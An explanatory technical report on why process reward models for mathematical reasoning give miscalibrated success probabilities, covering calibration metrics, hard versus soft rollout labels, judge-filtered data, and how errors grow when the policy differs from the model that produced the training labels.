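# Why process reward models are miscalibrated on models other than those that produced their training data

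## What a process reward model's score means, and what it is for the score to be calibrated

A process reward model (PRM) scores each step of a language model's reasoning. Developers use PRMs mostly on mathematics problems, either to pick the best of several finished solutions or to steer a solution as the language model writes it. The score is a number between 0 and 1, and people often read it as a probability, so that 0.9 after the third step would mean a 90 per cent chance that the solution ends in the right answer. This is correct only if the score is calibrated, meaning that about nine in ten of the solutions scoring 0.9 end in the right answer. Calibration is complicated for PRMs because the chance of a right answer depends on which language model writes the remaining steps.

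### Policies, prefixes and rollouts

A language model produces text one token (roughly, a word fragment) at a time and draws each token at random from a probability distribution, so two runs on the same question can give different solutions. On mathematics problems it usually writes intermediate steps before the answer, often one to a line. Researchers call such a model a policy, a term from reinforcement learning for a rule that turns a situation into probabilities over next actions. In *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024), the situation is the question and the steps so far, and the action is the next step. In work on PRMs, "the policy" is the language model whose reasoning the PRM scores and which will finish that reasoning.

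A prefix is the question together with the steps written so far. A rollout is one sampled continuation of a prefix to a final answer. A policy can produce many rollouts from a single prefix, some right and some wrong.

A PRM gives a score after every step, whereas an outcome reward model scores only the finished solution. In the most common design, which *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) calls discriminative, the PRM takes in the question and the partial solution, computes a single number and maps it to a score between 0 and 1. For example, the Qwen team tells users of one of its PRMs to insert a marker after each step and read the probability that the marker belongs to the class "positive".

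peiyi9979's model card for *Math-Shepherd*, an early openly released PRM, includes a small worked case. Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day; she eats three, bakes with four and sells the rest at 2 dollars each. How much does she take in per day? The card gives two solutions that differ only in the last step.

| Step | PRM score |
|---|---|
| 1. The ducks lay 16 eggs | 0.9955 |
| 2. After breakfast, 16 − 3 = 13 are left | 0.9958 |
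| 3. After baking, 13 − 4 = 9 are left | 0.9983 |
| 4. She earns 9 × 2 = 18; the answer is 18 | 0.9957 |
| 4, wrong version. She earns 9 × 2 = 17; the answer is 17 | 0.0240 |

The first three scores are the same in both solutions because the prefixes are the same. The PRM's input at step 3 is only the text through step 3, so it contains no information about which model will write step 4.

### Two readings of a score

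The score of 0.9983 after step 3 could mean that the step is almost certainly correct in saying that 13 − 4 is 9, or that a solution that has got this far will almost certainly reach the correct answer, 18.

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) uses the verdict reading. Human labellers marked each step of a solution as positive, negative or neutral, and the PRM learned to predict these labels. To score a whole solution, the paper multiplies the step scores and treats the product as the probability that every step is correct. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li et al., 2023) uses the forecast reading. It defines a step's quality as its potential to lead to the correct answer, and estimates that potential by having a language model continue from the step several times.

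Both kinds of model are called PRMs. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) would reserve the name for models that check the current step, and call a model that predicts future success a value model. In their view, training a PRM on the results of rollouts effectively mixes a value model into it. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey both kinds and point out that a logically correct step need not have a higher probability of leading to the right answer.

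A forecast of success depends on which model continues the solution, but a verdict on correctness does not. The equation 13 − 4 = 9 is true whichever model writes step 4. Suppose one policy almost never makes an error when it multiplies, and another makes one time in five. From the same three lines about the ducks, the first reaches 18 nearly every time and the second about 80 per cent of the time, so no single forecast is right for both.

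On harder problems, the two readings can differ completely. Setlur and colleagues give the example of a weak policy that writes one correct step and one incorrect step and rarely reaches the answer from either, while a strong policy completes the solution from both. Each step's correctness is the same under both policies, but the chance of success after it is low under the weak policy and high under the strong one.

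Park, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Know What You Don't Know*, make the dependence explicit in their definition. Given a question $q$ and a partial solution $x_{1:t}$ (the steps from 1 to $t$), the success probability under a language model $\pi$ is

$$p_\pi(q, x_{1:t}) = \Pr(\pi \text{ eventually yields a correct answer} \mid q, x_{1:t}).$$

The subscript $\pi$, which this report adds to their notation, is important because the chance of success depends on the model. Strictly, $\pi$ has to cover the sampling settings too, since changing how randomly a model picks its tokens also changes how often it succeeds. But a PRM's score depends only on $q$ and $x_{1:t}$.

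We can't observe $p_\pi$ directly, but we can estimate it by sampling $n$ rollouts from the model, starting at the prefix, and taking the fraction that are correct. Park and colleagues used $n = 8$. The signed error is the PRM score minus this estimate, so a positive value means overestimation. With eight rollouts and a true probability of 0.5, the standard error of the estimate is $\sqrt{0.25/8}$, or about 0.18, so the signed error on any one prefix is unreliable. Averages over many prefixes are much less noisy.

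Calling a PRM miscalibrated in this sense treats its score as a forecast of whether the solution will succeed. Park and colleagues find overestimation when they interpret scores as chances of eventual success. However, the PRM they tested most heavily comes from Zhang and colleagues, who wanted it to check steps. If a step is sound but a weak policy will probably fail to complete the solution from there, a score of 0.95 is a bad forecast but a good assessment of the step. Miscalibration still matters in practice, because anyone who uses the score to decide whether to continue a solution is using it as a forecast, whatever the PRM's developers intended.

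### Calibration and three ways to measure it

*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) explains calibration with a network that predicts whether a tumour is malignant. The network is calibrated if 40 per cent of tumours are malignant when it outputs 40 per cent, and likewise for every other output. Similarly, if a PRM is calibrated, the policy's success probability averages 0.7 across all prefixes that score 0.7, though it can be higher or lower on individual prefixes. Calibration therefore depends on the PRM, the policy and the collection of prefixes, and changing any of the three can break it.

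Write $\hat{y}_i$ for the PRM's score on prefix $i$, $y_i$ for the measured success rate there, and $n$ now for the number of prefixes. The Brier score, which began in weather forecasting, is the mean squared difference:

$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (\hat{y}_i - y_i)^2.$$

It penalises scores that are too low as much as scores that are too high. Park and colleagues therefore also report a positive Brier score, which counts overestimation only:

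$$\text{Brier}^{+} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max(\hat{y}_i - y_i,\, 0)^2.$$

Expected calibration error (ECE) works on groups. Sort the prefixes into bins $B_1, \dots, B_m$ by their score, take the average score and the average success rate in each bin, and average the absolute gaps, weighting each bin by the number of prefixes in it:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{m} \frac{|B_b|}{n}\,\bigl|\,\text{mean score in } B_b - \text{mean success in } B_b\,\bigr|.$$

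Here is an invented example with ten prefixes and eight rollouts from each.

| Prefix | PRM score | Correct rollouts | Measured success | Signed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8 of 8 | 1.00 | −0.10 |
| B | 0.90 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| C | 0.90 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | +0.15 |
| D | 0.90 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.40 |
| E | 0.70 | 4 of 8 | 0.50 | +0.20 |
| F | 0.70 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.45 |
| G | 0.70 | 6 of 8 | 0.75 | −0.05 |
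| H | 0.30 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.05 |
| I | 0.30 | 0 of 8 | 0.00 | +0.30 |
| J | 0.30 | 2 of 8 | 0.25 | +0.05 |

The squared errors add up to 0.555, so the Brier score is 0.0555. Nearly all of the error is overestimation, since dropping the two underestimates, A and G, leaves a sum of 0.5425 and a positive Brier score of 0.0543.

To compute ECE, we treat each distinct score as a bin. The four prefixes scored 0.90 have an average success rate of 0.75, a gap of 0.15. The three scored 0.70 average 0.50, a gap of 0.20, and the three scored 0.30 average 0.167, a gap of 0.133. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the ten prefixes gives an ECE of 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.20 + 0.3 × 0.133 = 0.16. Errors within a bin partly cancel, because ECE uses only the bin's average. For example, prefixes A and D share a bin, but A's score is too low and D's is much too high.

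Because of that cancellation, ECE can be low even when the scores don't distinguish good prefixes from bad ones, which is a well-known limitation. Suppose the PRM is replaced with a program that always outputs 0.50, the average success rate of these ten prefixes. All ten land in one bin, where the mean score and the mean success are both 0.50, so ECE is exactly zero. On fresh prefixes, it would differ from zero only by sampling error. Yet the program gives the same score to prefix A, which always succeeds, and prefix I, which never does. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) makes the same observation about rain. A forecaster who gives the long-run frequency of rain every morning is calibrated, but more refined forecasts are more useful to someone deciding what to do that day.

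Hartline and colleagues show that a forecaster who always answers 0.5 can get a lower ECE than one who reports every true probability exactly. In their example, the true probabilities lie anywhere between 1/3 and 2/3, each outcome is yes or no, and every distinct prediction forms its own group. The constant forecaster's error shrinks towards zero as the sample grows, but the perfect forecaster's error is at least 1/3, because each of its groups holds a single outcome, recorded as 0 or 1, and every prediction is at least 1/3 away from both. Wider bins and success rates over several rollouts both reduce this problem for PRMs, but a low ECE alone is weak evidence that a score is good.

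The Brier score catches the constant program. Its Brier score on the ten prefixes is 0.0875, worse than the overoptimistic PRM's 0.0555. *Minimum-Risk Recalibration of Classifiers* (2023) gives the identity behind this. For a prediction $f$ and an outcome $Y$,

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{Var}(Y) - \underbrace{\text{Var}(\mathbb{E}[Y \mid f])}_{\text{sharpness}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[(f - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid f])^2\bigr]}_{\text{lack of calibration}}.$$

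Sharpness is how much of the variation in outcomes the predictions capture. For the PRM in the table, the three terms are 0.0875 − 0.0583 + 0.0263, which gives 0.0555. For the constant program, they are 0.0875 − 0 + 0. The PRM's sharpness lowers its Brier score by more than its miscalibration raises it. Under this identity, even a calibrated PRM usually has a Brier score above zero, because prefixes with the same score still differ in how often they succeed.

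### Ranking well with the wrong numbers

PRMs are often used in ways that don't require probabilities. In best-of-N, for example, the policy writes $N$ complete solutions to the same question, the PRM scores each one, and the system returns the one with the highest score. Because a PRM scores each step separately, this requires a rule for combining the step scores into a single score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiply the step scores, while Wang and colleagues take the lowest.

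Beam search applies the PRM earlier, to partial solutions. The system keeps $K$ of them at a time. The policy proposes $M$ possible next steps for each, the PRM scores all $K \times M$ extended prefixes, and the system keeps only the best $K$. It discards the rest permanently, so a low score at an early step can eliminate a good solution. Park and colleagues used $K = M = 8$, so each round cut 64 candidates to eight.

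In both procedures only the order of the scores matters. As Park and colleagues note, any monotonic transformation of the true success probability preserves the ranking and changes the calibration. In the ten-prefix example, replacing 0.90, 0.70 and 0.30 with the average success rates of their bins, 0.75, 0.50 and 0.167, keeps the order but lowers ECE from 0.16 to zero and the Brier score to 0.029. Replacing the original scores with 0.99, 0.97 and 0.95 also keeps the order but raises ECE to 0.47. A search that keeps the top-scoring prefixes would make the same choices with all three sets of scores.

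Miscalibration can change how solutions rank by the product of their step scores, even when it keeps the individual step scores in order. For example, a solution with step scores 0.98 and 0.40 has a product of 0.39, and one with 0.65 and 0.65 has a product of 0.42, so the second ranks higher. If every step score moves halfway to 1, the products become 0.693 and 0.681, and the first ranks higher. Miscalibration that keeps scores in order exactly preserves rankings by a single score or by the lowest step score, but only roughly preserves rankings by product.

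Other kinds of models can also be accurate but poorly calibrated. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) reported that newer networks made fewer classification errors than older ones, but their probabilities were less well calibrated. Similarly, a PRM can become well regarded for its results in best-of-N tests, which reward good ranking, without anyone having checked whether its scores are calibrated.

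The size of a PRM's score matters when someone uses it to decide whether to abandon a solution that has become too unlikely to succeed, whether to answer "I don't know", or how many more attempts to make at a question. These decisions require $p_\pi$ for the policy actually in use. But an off-the-shelf PRM, one used as its developers released it, doesn't take the policy as an input. If its training labels came from rollouts, they recorded how often one particular model succeeded, and that may not be the model whose reasoning the PRM is now scoring.

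## How the training data ties a process reward model to particular models

To make training data for a PRM, developers have a language model, called the generator, write solutions to problems with known answers. They cut each solution into steps, usually at line breaks, and attach a label to each prefix. The label can come from a human reader, a language model acting as a judge, or the rollouts of a language model called the completer. The developers then train another language model, the PRM, to predict the labels from the text.

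The generator determines which text the PRM is trained on, and the completer determines which model's success the rollout labels measure. One model often does both jobs, but the two dependencies cause different errors. A PRM may misinterpret text that is unlike the generator's. Even when it interprets the text correctly, it can overestimate the chance of success for a policy weaker than the completer.

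Training doesn't correct for either. Suppose the labels on some kind of prefix average $\bar{y}$. The usual training loss, cross-entropy, charges a score $s$ on those prefixes an average of

$$-\bar{y}\log s - (1-\bar{y})\log(1-s),$$

and setting the derivative to zero gives $s = \bar{y}$. Squared error has the same minimum. So a PRM that learns its data perfectly outputs the average label, and the meaning of its score depends on what the labels average to. The language model from which the developers build the PRM affects only how close it gets to that average.

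### Human labels

The oldest method covered here uses human labellers instead of a completer. To make the PRM800K dataset in 2023, Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4's base model to write one step per line and sampled its solutions to problems from MATH, a collection of competition mathematics problems. The labellers marked about 800,000 steps across 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems.

The labels in PRM800K don't depend on how often any model would succeed, but the labelled solutions all come from one generator and aren't a random sample of its work. Because human labelling was expensive, the researchers looked for solutions that their best PRM so far had scored highly but that ended in a wrong answer. They retrained that PRM several times along the way and used it to find more of them. Labelling also stopped at the first incorrect step, so the data contains very little about what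 comes after a mistake. A PRM could therefore be well calibrated as a checker of steps on PRM800K but poorly calibrated on an ordinary sample from the same generator.

*Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning Beyond Accuracy* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduces ReasonEval, a family of PRMs trained on the PRM800K labels. ReasonEval outputs a probability for each of the three labels, positive, neutral and negative, and its validity score is the sum of the first two. A step with probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 gets a validity score of 0.9, which estimates how likely a PRM800K labeller would be to mark the step positive or neutral. Labellers could mark a step neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, so a solution can have high validity scores throughout without getting closer to an answer.

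### Rollout labels

Later in 2023, Wang and colleagues made the data for Math-Shepherd with a completer instead of human readers. They trained generators with 7 and 13 billion parameters on MATH and on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and each generator wrote 15 solutions per problem. Removing duplicates left about 440,000 solutions. The completer, LLemma-7B, sampled eight rollouts from each step of these solutions, which would come to 3.5 million rollouts even if each solution had only one step.

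The team also labelled 160 GSM8K steps by hand and found that 86 per cent of the hard labels matched the human ones. But this check used LLaMA2-70B as the completer, with four rollouts per step, so the figure doesn't measure the accuracy of the dataset's labels.

The same check showed that the quality of the labels depends on the completer's training data. When the team removed the questions behind those 160 steps from LLaMA2-70B's training data, its labels got markedly worse, and they concluded that a completer should be trained on the questions in advance. That is sensible if the label is meant to judge the step, but it is a problem if the label is used as a forecast, because the labels then record the success of a model already trained on these questions. LLemma-7B had been trained on MetaMath, an expanded set of the same kind of training problems, and it would probably succeed less often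 from equally good prefixes on new questions.

RLHFlow's *RLHF-Reward-Modeling*, an open-source project from 2024, repeated the recipe with 16 rollouts per step. It produced one dataset with Mistral-7B fine-tuned on MetaMath and another with deepseek-math-7b-instruct. In each case the same model appears to have written the solutions and completed them. The DeepSeek model is stronger, solving 42.4 per cent of MATH problems at the first attempt against 28.4 for the Mistral model, though RLHFlow puts the DeepSeek figure at 38.4 in a model card. The same prefix would therefore usually be more likely to get a positive label if the DeepSeek model completed it.

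The solution text also differs. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports an average of 333 tokens per solution in the DeepSeek data and 237 in the Mistral data. Swapping one RLHFlow PRM for the other therefore changes both the generator and the completer, and either could cause a difference in the PRMs' scores.

Zhang and colleagues built the training data for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, released in January 2025, from about 500,000 problems with six to eight solutions each. Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct models with 7 and 72 billion parameters wrote the solutions. For each solution prefix, the Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct model of the same size as the one that wrote it then generated eight completions. The PRM's input doesn't include the completer's size, so where the text gives no clue, the PRM learns a blend of the two sizes' success rates. Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct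 then checked every step, and the team discarded each solution for which this check and the completions differed on where the first error was.

| PRM | Generator | Completer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd | 7B and 13B models trained on GSM8K and MATH | LLemma-7B, 8 rollouts | Hard: 1 if any rollout succeeds |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Mistral-8B | Mistral-7B fine-tuned on MetaMath | Apparently the same model, 16 rollouts | Hard: 1 if any rollout succeeds |
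| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | deepseek-math-7b-instruct | Apparently the same model, 16 rollouts | Hard: 1 if any rollout succeeds |
| Skywork-PRM (1.5B and 7B) | Fine-tuned Llama-2 and Qwen2-Math models, according to Liu, Gao and colleagues | Not in the model card | Not in the model card |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM (7B and 72B) | Qwen2-Math-Instruct and Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct, 7B and 72B | Qwen2.5-Math-Instruct of matching size, 8 rollouts | Hard: 1 if any rollout succeeds, kept only where a judge agrees |
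| ReasonEval | GPT-4-based generator of PRM800K | None | Human: positive, neutral or negative |

The Skywork row relies on the list of data sources that Liu, Gao and colleagues compiled, because Skywork's model card names only the base models. For Math-Shepherd, that list conflicts with the original paper. The list gives Mistral-7B fine-tuned on MetaMath as the source of the data, which fits RLHFlow's Mistral dataset better. Wang and colleagues did use Mistral-7B, but as a base for reward models and as a policy to improve with them. RLHFlow's model card for the PRM trained on DeepSeek data makes a similar mistake by describing the data as Mistral-generated. Readers therefore have to check the original paper to find out which model's success a score predicts, and sometimes the paper doesn't include that information.

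Liu, Gao and colleagues call a PRM on-policy if its training data came from the policy it will score, and offline otherwise. A PRM could also fall between the two, for example if it was trained on the policy's own text but with another model's success rates.

### Why hard labels overestimate even the completer's own success

At least four of the PRMs in the table learned from labels that are 1 if any rollout reaches the correct answer. Write $p$ for the completer's success probability on a prefix. All $N$ rollouts fail with probability $(1-p)^N$, so the average label is

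$$\mathbb{E}[\text{hard label}] = 1-(1-p)^N.$$

With $p = 0.2$ and $N = 8$, this is $1 - 0.8^8 = 0.83$. A PRM that had learned these labels perfectly would give 0.83 to a prefix that its own completer finishes correctly one time in five, so this error occurs even without a change of model.

| Completer's success probability | Average hard label, 8 rollouts | Average hard label, 16 rollouts |
|---|---|---|
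| 0.05 | 0.337 | 0.560 |
| 0.10 | 0.570 | 0.815 |
| 0.20 | 0.832 | 0.972 |
| 0.30 | 0.942 | 0.997 |
| 0.50 | 0.996 | 1.000 |

The average label exceeds $p$ everywhere strictly between 0 and 1. With eight rollouts, the gap is widest at about $p = 0.26$, where the label averages 0.91, an overestimate of 0.65. With 16 rollouts, the widest gap grows to 0.78. More sampling makes the label a worse forecast, although it normally improves an estimate. This happens because the label records whether the completer can ever reach the answer from this prefix, and with enough attempts it nearly always can. Wang and colleagues reported a related decline when they checked hard labels against a hand-labelled sample, with accuracy falling beyond four rollouts. They suspected that extra attempts were reaching the right answer despite bad steps.

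The formula rises with $p$, so ranking prefixes by a single score gives the same order as ranking them by $p$. In principle one could recover $p$ with $p = 1-(1-s)^{1/N}$, but in practice the top of the scale is too compressed. For $N = 8$, scores of 0.99, 0.999 and 0.9999 correspond to success probabilities of 0.44, 0.58 and 0.68, so the PRM would have to be accurate to the fourth decimal place.

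A stricter threshold distorts the forecast differently, making low probabilities too low and high ones too high. If a prefix counts as good only when at least four of eight rollouts succeed, a prefix with $p = 0.2$ gets a positive label 6 per cent of the time, and one with $p = 0.8$ gets it 99 per cent of the time.

Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from 1/8 to 7/8. As the threshold rose, the PRMs got worse at both best-of-8 selection and locating errors, so the team recommended the any-success rule. Neither test penalises an inflated probability. Wang and colleagues used hard labels because soft labels did not produce a better verifier, and hard labels fitted into ordinary language-model training, with one special token for "has potential" and another for "no potential".

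### Soft labels and sampling noise

A soft label is the share of sampled rollouts that succeed, and its average over repeated sampling is exactly $p$, the probability that a rollout succeeds. *PRM-BAS* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used soft labels to train a PRM for models that reason about images as well as text. The team split the reasoning into chunks of 30 tokens. At each point the policy proposed several next chunks, and the team ran a set of rollouts from each, recorded the success rate as the training target, and continued from the chunk with the highest rate. They wanted the PRM to estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer, since models with long chains of reasoning can notice a wrong step and recover from it. Soft labels suit that purpose, but they still measure the success rate of the model that produced the rollouts.

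Individual soft labels are noisy because each is a success rate measured from a few rollouts. At $p = 0.5$, the standard error only falls from 0.18 with eight rollouts to 0.125 with 16 and 0.09 with 32. Eight rollouts also allow only nine possible labels, and a prefix with a true success probability of 0.1 gets a label of exactly zero 43 per cent of the time.

Hu and colleagues found that success rates varied most at early steps, so they spent more rollouts there. They also trained the PRM to rank alternative chunks, using only pairs whose labels differed by more than 0.3. That margin still lets some noise through, because with eight rollouts each, two prefixes that both have a true success probability of 0.5 would get labels more than 0.3 apart about one time in five.

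This noise averages out over many similar prefixes, so a PRM trained on enough of them can get close to $p$. More data does not remove the inflation from hard labels, because their average is $1-(1-p)^N$ rather than $p$.

Choosing which examples to keep can introduce a bias. Hu and colleagues balanced their data so that, among the alternatives at each point, the ratio of labels above 0.5 to labels at or below it stayed between 1:3 and 3:1. Dropping examples based on their noisy labels can shift the average label of those that remain, so the fitted score may not match $p$ even for the model that did the rollouts.

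### Labels that a judge has filtered

Zhang and colleagues see soft labels differently because they want the PRM to check whether each step is correct. They consider a soft label of 0.4 on a correct step an error in the data, one that makes correct and incorrect steps harder to tell apart. In their tests, hard and soft labels did about equally well before filtering, but hard labels did much better after it.

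Filtering changes what the labels mean, because every remaining label matches the judge's and no longer reflects the completer's success probability. Suppose the completer succeeds 20 per cent of the time from a correct step. With probability 0.83, at least one of eight rollouts succeeds, so the label is 1, the judge agrees, and the example is kept. With probability 0.17, every rollout fails and the label is 0, but the judge finds no error, so the team discards the solution. The average label for such steps is therefore 0.83 before filtering and 1 afterwards. If the step were wrong and the completer recovered from it equally often, the average after filtering would be 0.

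The completer still influences which solutions pass the filter. If a solution has six correct steps and the completer's success probability is 0.2 at each, the chance that every step gets at least one successful rollout is $0.83^6$, or about 33 per cent. At a success probability of 0.5, it is 98 per cent. Filtering therefore removes correct solutions far more often when the problem is hard for the completer. The removed solutions include those in which a correct step was labelled 0 because every rollout from it failed. These would have trained the PRM to lower its score when a solution is correct so far but unlikely to be finished correctly. In one of Zhang and colleagues' experiments, filtering kept only about 40 per cent of 860,000 examples.

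The same experiments give some evidence that PRMs learn different things from rollout labels and judge labels. The team labelled the same 860,000 solutions both ways and trained a PRM on each set of labels. Both were tested on ProcessBench, where a model has to find the first wrong step in a solution or conclude that there is none. On problems from Omni-MATH, the hardest part of the benchmark, the PRM trained on judge labels accepted 95 per cent of the error-free solutions, while the one trained on rollout labels accepted only 54 per cent. This is what one would expect if the PRM trained on rollout labels had learned to predict whether a solution would succeed, since on very hard problems even a correct start often leads to a wrong answer.

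The pattern isn't consistent, however. A PRM that the team trained on Math-Shepherd's data, which also uses rollout labels, approved nearly everything. It passed 95 per cent of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 4 per cent of the faulty ones.

The best way to combine step scores into one score for a whole solution also depended on the labels. The last step's score worked better than the product or the minimum with rollout labels, but worse than either with human or judge labels. This makes sense if a rollout-trained score is a forecast, because the last forecast already accounts for the earlier steps, and multiplying forecasts would count the same information repeatedly.

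### Recipes in use since 2025

The PRMs in the table date from 2023 to early 2025. They still matter for calibration because Park and colleagues, who measured the overestimation, tested mostly Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which is one of them. Newer projects combine the older kinds of label and add a new one.

Rollouts are still used despite their noise and the compute they require, both of which *SCAN* (2025) aims to reduce. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a PRM for writing software tests that labels steps by relative progress. A step is positive if the success rate after it is high enough compared with the rate before it. Suppose a routine step leaves a strong completer's success rate unchanged at 0.9 and a weak one's unchanged at 0.3. The step gets the same label from both, so some of the dependence on the completer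 cancels. The dependence doesn't cancel when a step solves the hard part of the task, which might raise the weak completer's rate from 0.1 to 0.6 but hardly change the strong one's. Human reviewers checked 450 of these labels and corrected about 10 per cent.

Other projects use a judge alone. In *PRO-Step* (2026), which concerns systems that search for documents before answering, the language model QwQ-32B labelled the steps. Human reviewers agreed with 84 per cent of its labels in a sample of 50 solutions. In an audit, a stronger language model largely agreed with the labels on answer steps (a kappa of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but its agreement on intermediate reasoning steps was little better than chance (0.12). Labels made this way depend on the judge's opinion rather than on any model's ability to finish the problem, and a different judge might well have labelled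 the reasoning steps differently.

The newest labels come from formal verification. *LeanPRM* (2026) translates each step of a proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check mathematics, and gives a negative label to any step that fails the check. This method also removes the completer, but the translation can be wrong. In one example, a step correctly uses the fact that $x - y$ divides $x^m - y^m$, but it is labeled "incorrect" because the Lean version refers to the relevant library result in a form that the installed library doesn't accept.

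Formal checks suit mathematics better than open-ended tasks. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out that when a model acts as an agent, a single action is often not clearly correct or incorrect, so developers have to estimate its value from the eventual outcome. That outcome depends on which model takes the remaining actions.

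## Why the score stops being a probability when the policy changes

A PRM's score is supposed to estimate what reinforcement learning calls a value function. The value function $V^\pi$ of a policy $\pi$ gives the average total reward that $\pi$ collects from a given situation onwards. If the situation is a prefix $x$ and the only reward is 1 for a correct final answer, $V^\pi(x)$ is the success probability $p_\pi$.

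People who train language models with reinforcement learning already expect value estimates to go out of date. *V0* (Zhang, Yao et al., 2026) describes the traditional setup, in which a second network learns to predict how well the policy will do. Every update to the policy makes those predictions slightly wrong, so developers have to keep training the two together. An off-the-shelf PRM trained on rollouts is like a value network that is no longer updated but is used with a different policy.

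### Three sources of error

Write $f(x)$ for the PRM's score on a prefix, $V^\mu(x)$ for the completer's success probability and $V^\pi(x)$ for the policy's. Write $T(x)$ for the average label that the developers' procedure would give the prefix if they repeated it many times. $T$ has a value for every prefix, including those that never appeared in the training data. Then

$$f - V^\pi = \underbrace{(f - T)}_{\text{fitting error}} + \underbrace{(T - V^\mu)}_{\text{label error}} + \underbrace{(V^\mu - V^\pi)}_{\text{completion gap}}.$$

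The equation holds by algebra, since $T$ and $V^\mu$ cancel. The split is this report's own way of organising the causes. The closest published version, in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (Qiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), has two terms. The paper calls $f - V^\mu$ "PRM uncertainty", which it attributes to insufficient data and imperfect training, and calls $V^\mu - V^\pi$ "policy uncertainty".

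Two terms are enough for their experiments because their PRMs learn from soft labels, which average to $V^\mu$. Hard labels don't, so $f - V^\mu$ then includes an error that neither more data nor better training would reduce, and that error needs its own term.

Some PRMs have no completer because human readers or a judge model supplied the labels. There is then no $V^\mu$, and the label error and completion gap merge into $T - V^\pi$, the difference between a verdict on the steps so far and the policy's chance of finishing correctly.

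### Two PRMs on one prefix

Suppose the completer finishes a certain prefix correctly 30 per cent of the time and the policy does so 10 per cent of the time. One PRM learned from hard labels based on eight rollouts, and the other learned from soft labels. For this prefix, the hard labels average 0.94 and the soft labels average 0.30. Neither PRM fits its labels perfectly, so they score the prefix 0.95 and 0.33.

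| | Hard-label PRM | Soft-label PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.95 | 0.33 |
| Average label | 0.94 | 0.30 |
| Fitting error | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Label error | 0.64 | 0 |
| Completion gap | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Total signed error | 0.85 | 0.23 |

The hard-label PRM fits its labels more closely, but its score is much further from the policy's true success rate of 0.10. Most of this error doesn't come from the change of policy, because the PRM would overestimate even the completer's own success rate by 0.65. Inflated scores on a new policy are therefore weak evidence that the new policy caused the inflation. Telling the causes apart requires sampling rollouts from both the completer and the policy on the same prefixes.

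More training data from the completer would bring the fitting error towards zero. The score would then settle at 0.94 with hard labels and 0.30 with soft ones, leaving errors of 0.84 and 0.20. Switching from hard to soft labels would therefore remove 0.64 of the error. The other 0.20 would remain because the data contains no rollouts from the policy, so nothing in it would move the score from 0.30 towards the policy's value of 0.10.

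Estimating the score's uncertainty doesn't help either. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a PRM to output a distribution over possible success probabilities, with a mean $m$ that serves as the score and a concentration $\kappa$ that is higher when the estimate is more reliable. The standard deviation is $\sqrt{m(1-m)/(\kappa+1)}$. With a mean of 0.30 and a concentration of 200, that is 0.03, so the policy's actual success probability of 0.10 lies about six standard deviations away. This small standard deviation could be justified for the completer even though the score is wrong for the policy. The paper defines success probability without saying which policy continues the solution, and its training objective deals with the noise in counting successes from a limited number of rollouts.

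Setlur and colleagues treat best-of-$K$ sampling as a policy. If this policy can always recognise a correct answer, it succeeds whenever at least one of its $K$ attempts is correct, so its success probability follows the same formula as the average hard label. The hard-label PRM's 0.94 is therefore an accurate forecast for the completer with eight attempts and a perfect checker, but the policy in the example is weaker than the completer and gets only one attempt.

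### How the errors respond to a new policy

If a new policy completes a fixed prefix, the score and the average label stay the same, and only the completion gap changes. In practice, the new policy usually writes the prefix too, which can change all three errors.

Fitting error tends to grow on unfamiliar text. Qiao and colleagues trained a PRM on problems that combine text and images, but left out the geometry dataset Geometry3K. On held-out examples from a familiar source, the errors centred on zero. On Geometry3K they were much larger, although the labels came from the same rollout policy. This test changed the problems rather than the model that wrote the solutions, but unfamiliar writing could plausibly have a similar effect.

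Step length is one feature of the writing that seems to matter. Liu, Gao and colleagues compared the two RLHFlow PRMs, which share a base model. Steps averaged 47 tokens in the Mistral data and 58 in the DeepSeek data. With the same policy and search budget, the PRM trained on the DeepSeek data led to solutions that used nearly twice as many tokens. In one case, the Mistral-trained PRM gave high scores to short solutions that were wrong. The team suspects that training biased the PRMs toward the lengths in their data. The completers also differed, so the comparison doesn't show that length was the cause.

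Reasoning models trained to produce long solutions, such as the DeepSeek-R1 family, are a harder case. They often try an approach, notice a problem and start again. The PRMs described so far mostly learned from short solutions, with few examples of a wrong step followed by a correction. The fitting error could therefore make the score too low for a solution that is about to recover, or too high for a confident restart that fails.

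The completer and the labelling method determine the label error at a given prefix, but the average error also depends on which prefixes occur. With hard labels from eight rollouts, the error is 0.05 at a prefix where the completer succeeds 95 per cent of the time and 0.64 at one where it succeeds 30 per cent of the time. Moving from easy questions to moderately hard ones therefore inflates the scores, even if the completer and the policy are the same model.

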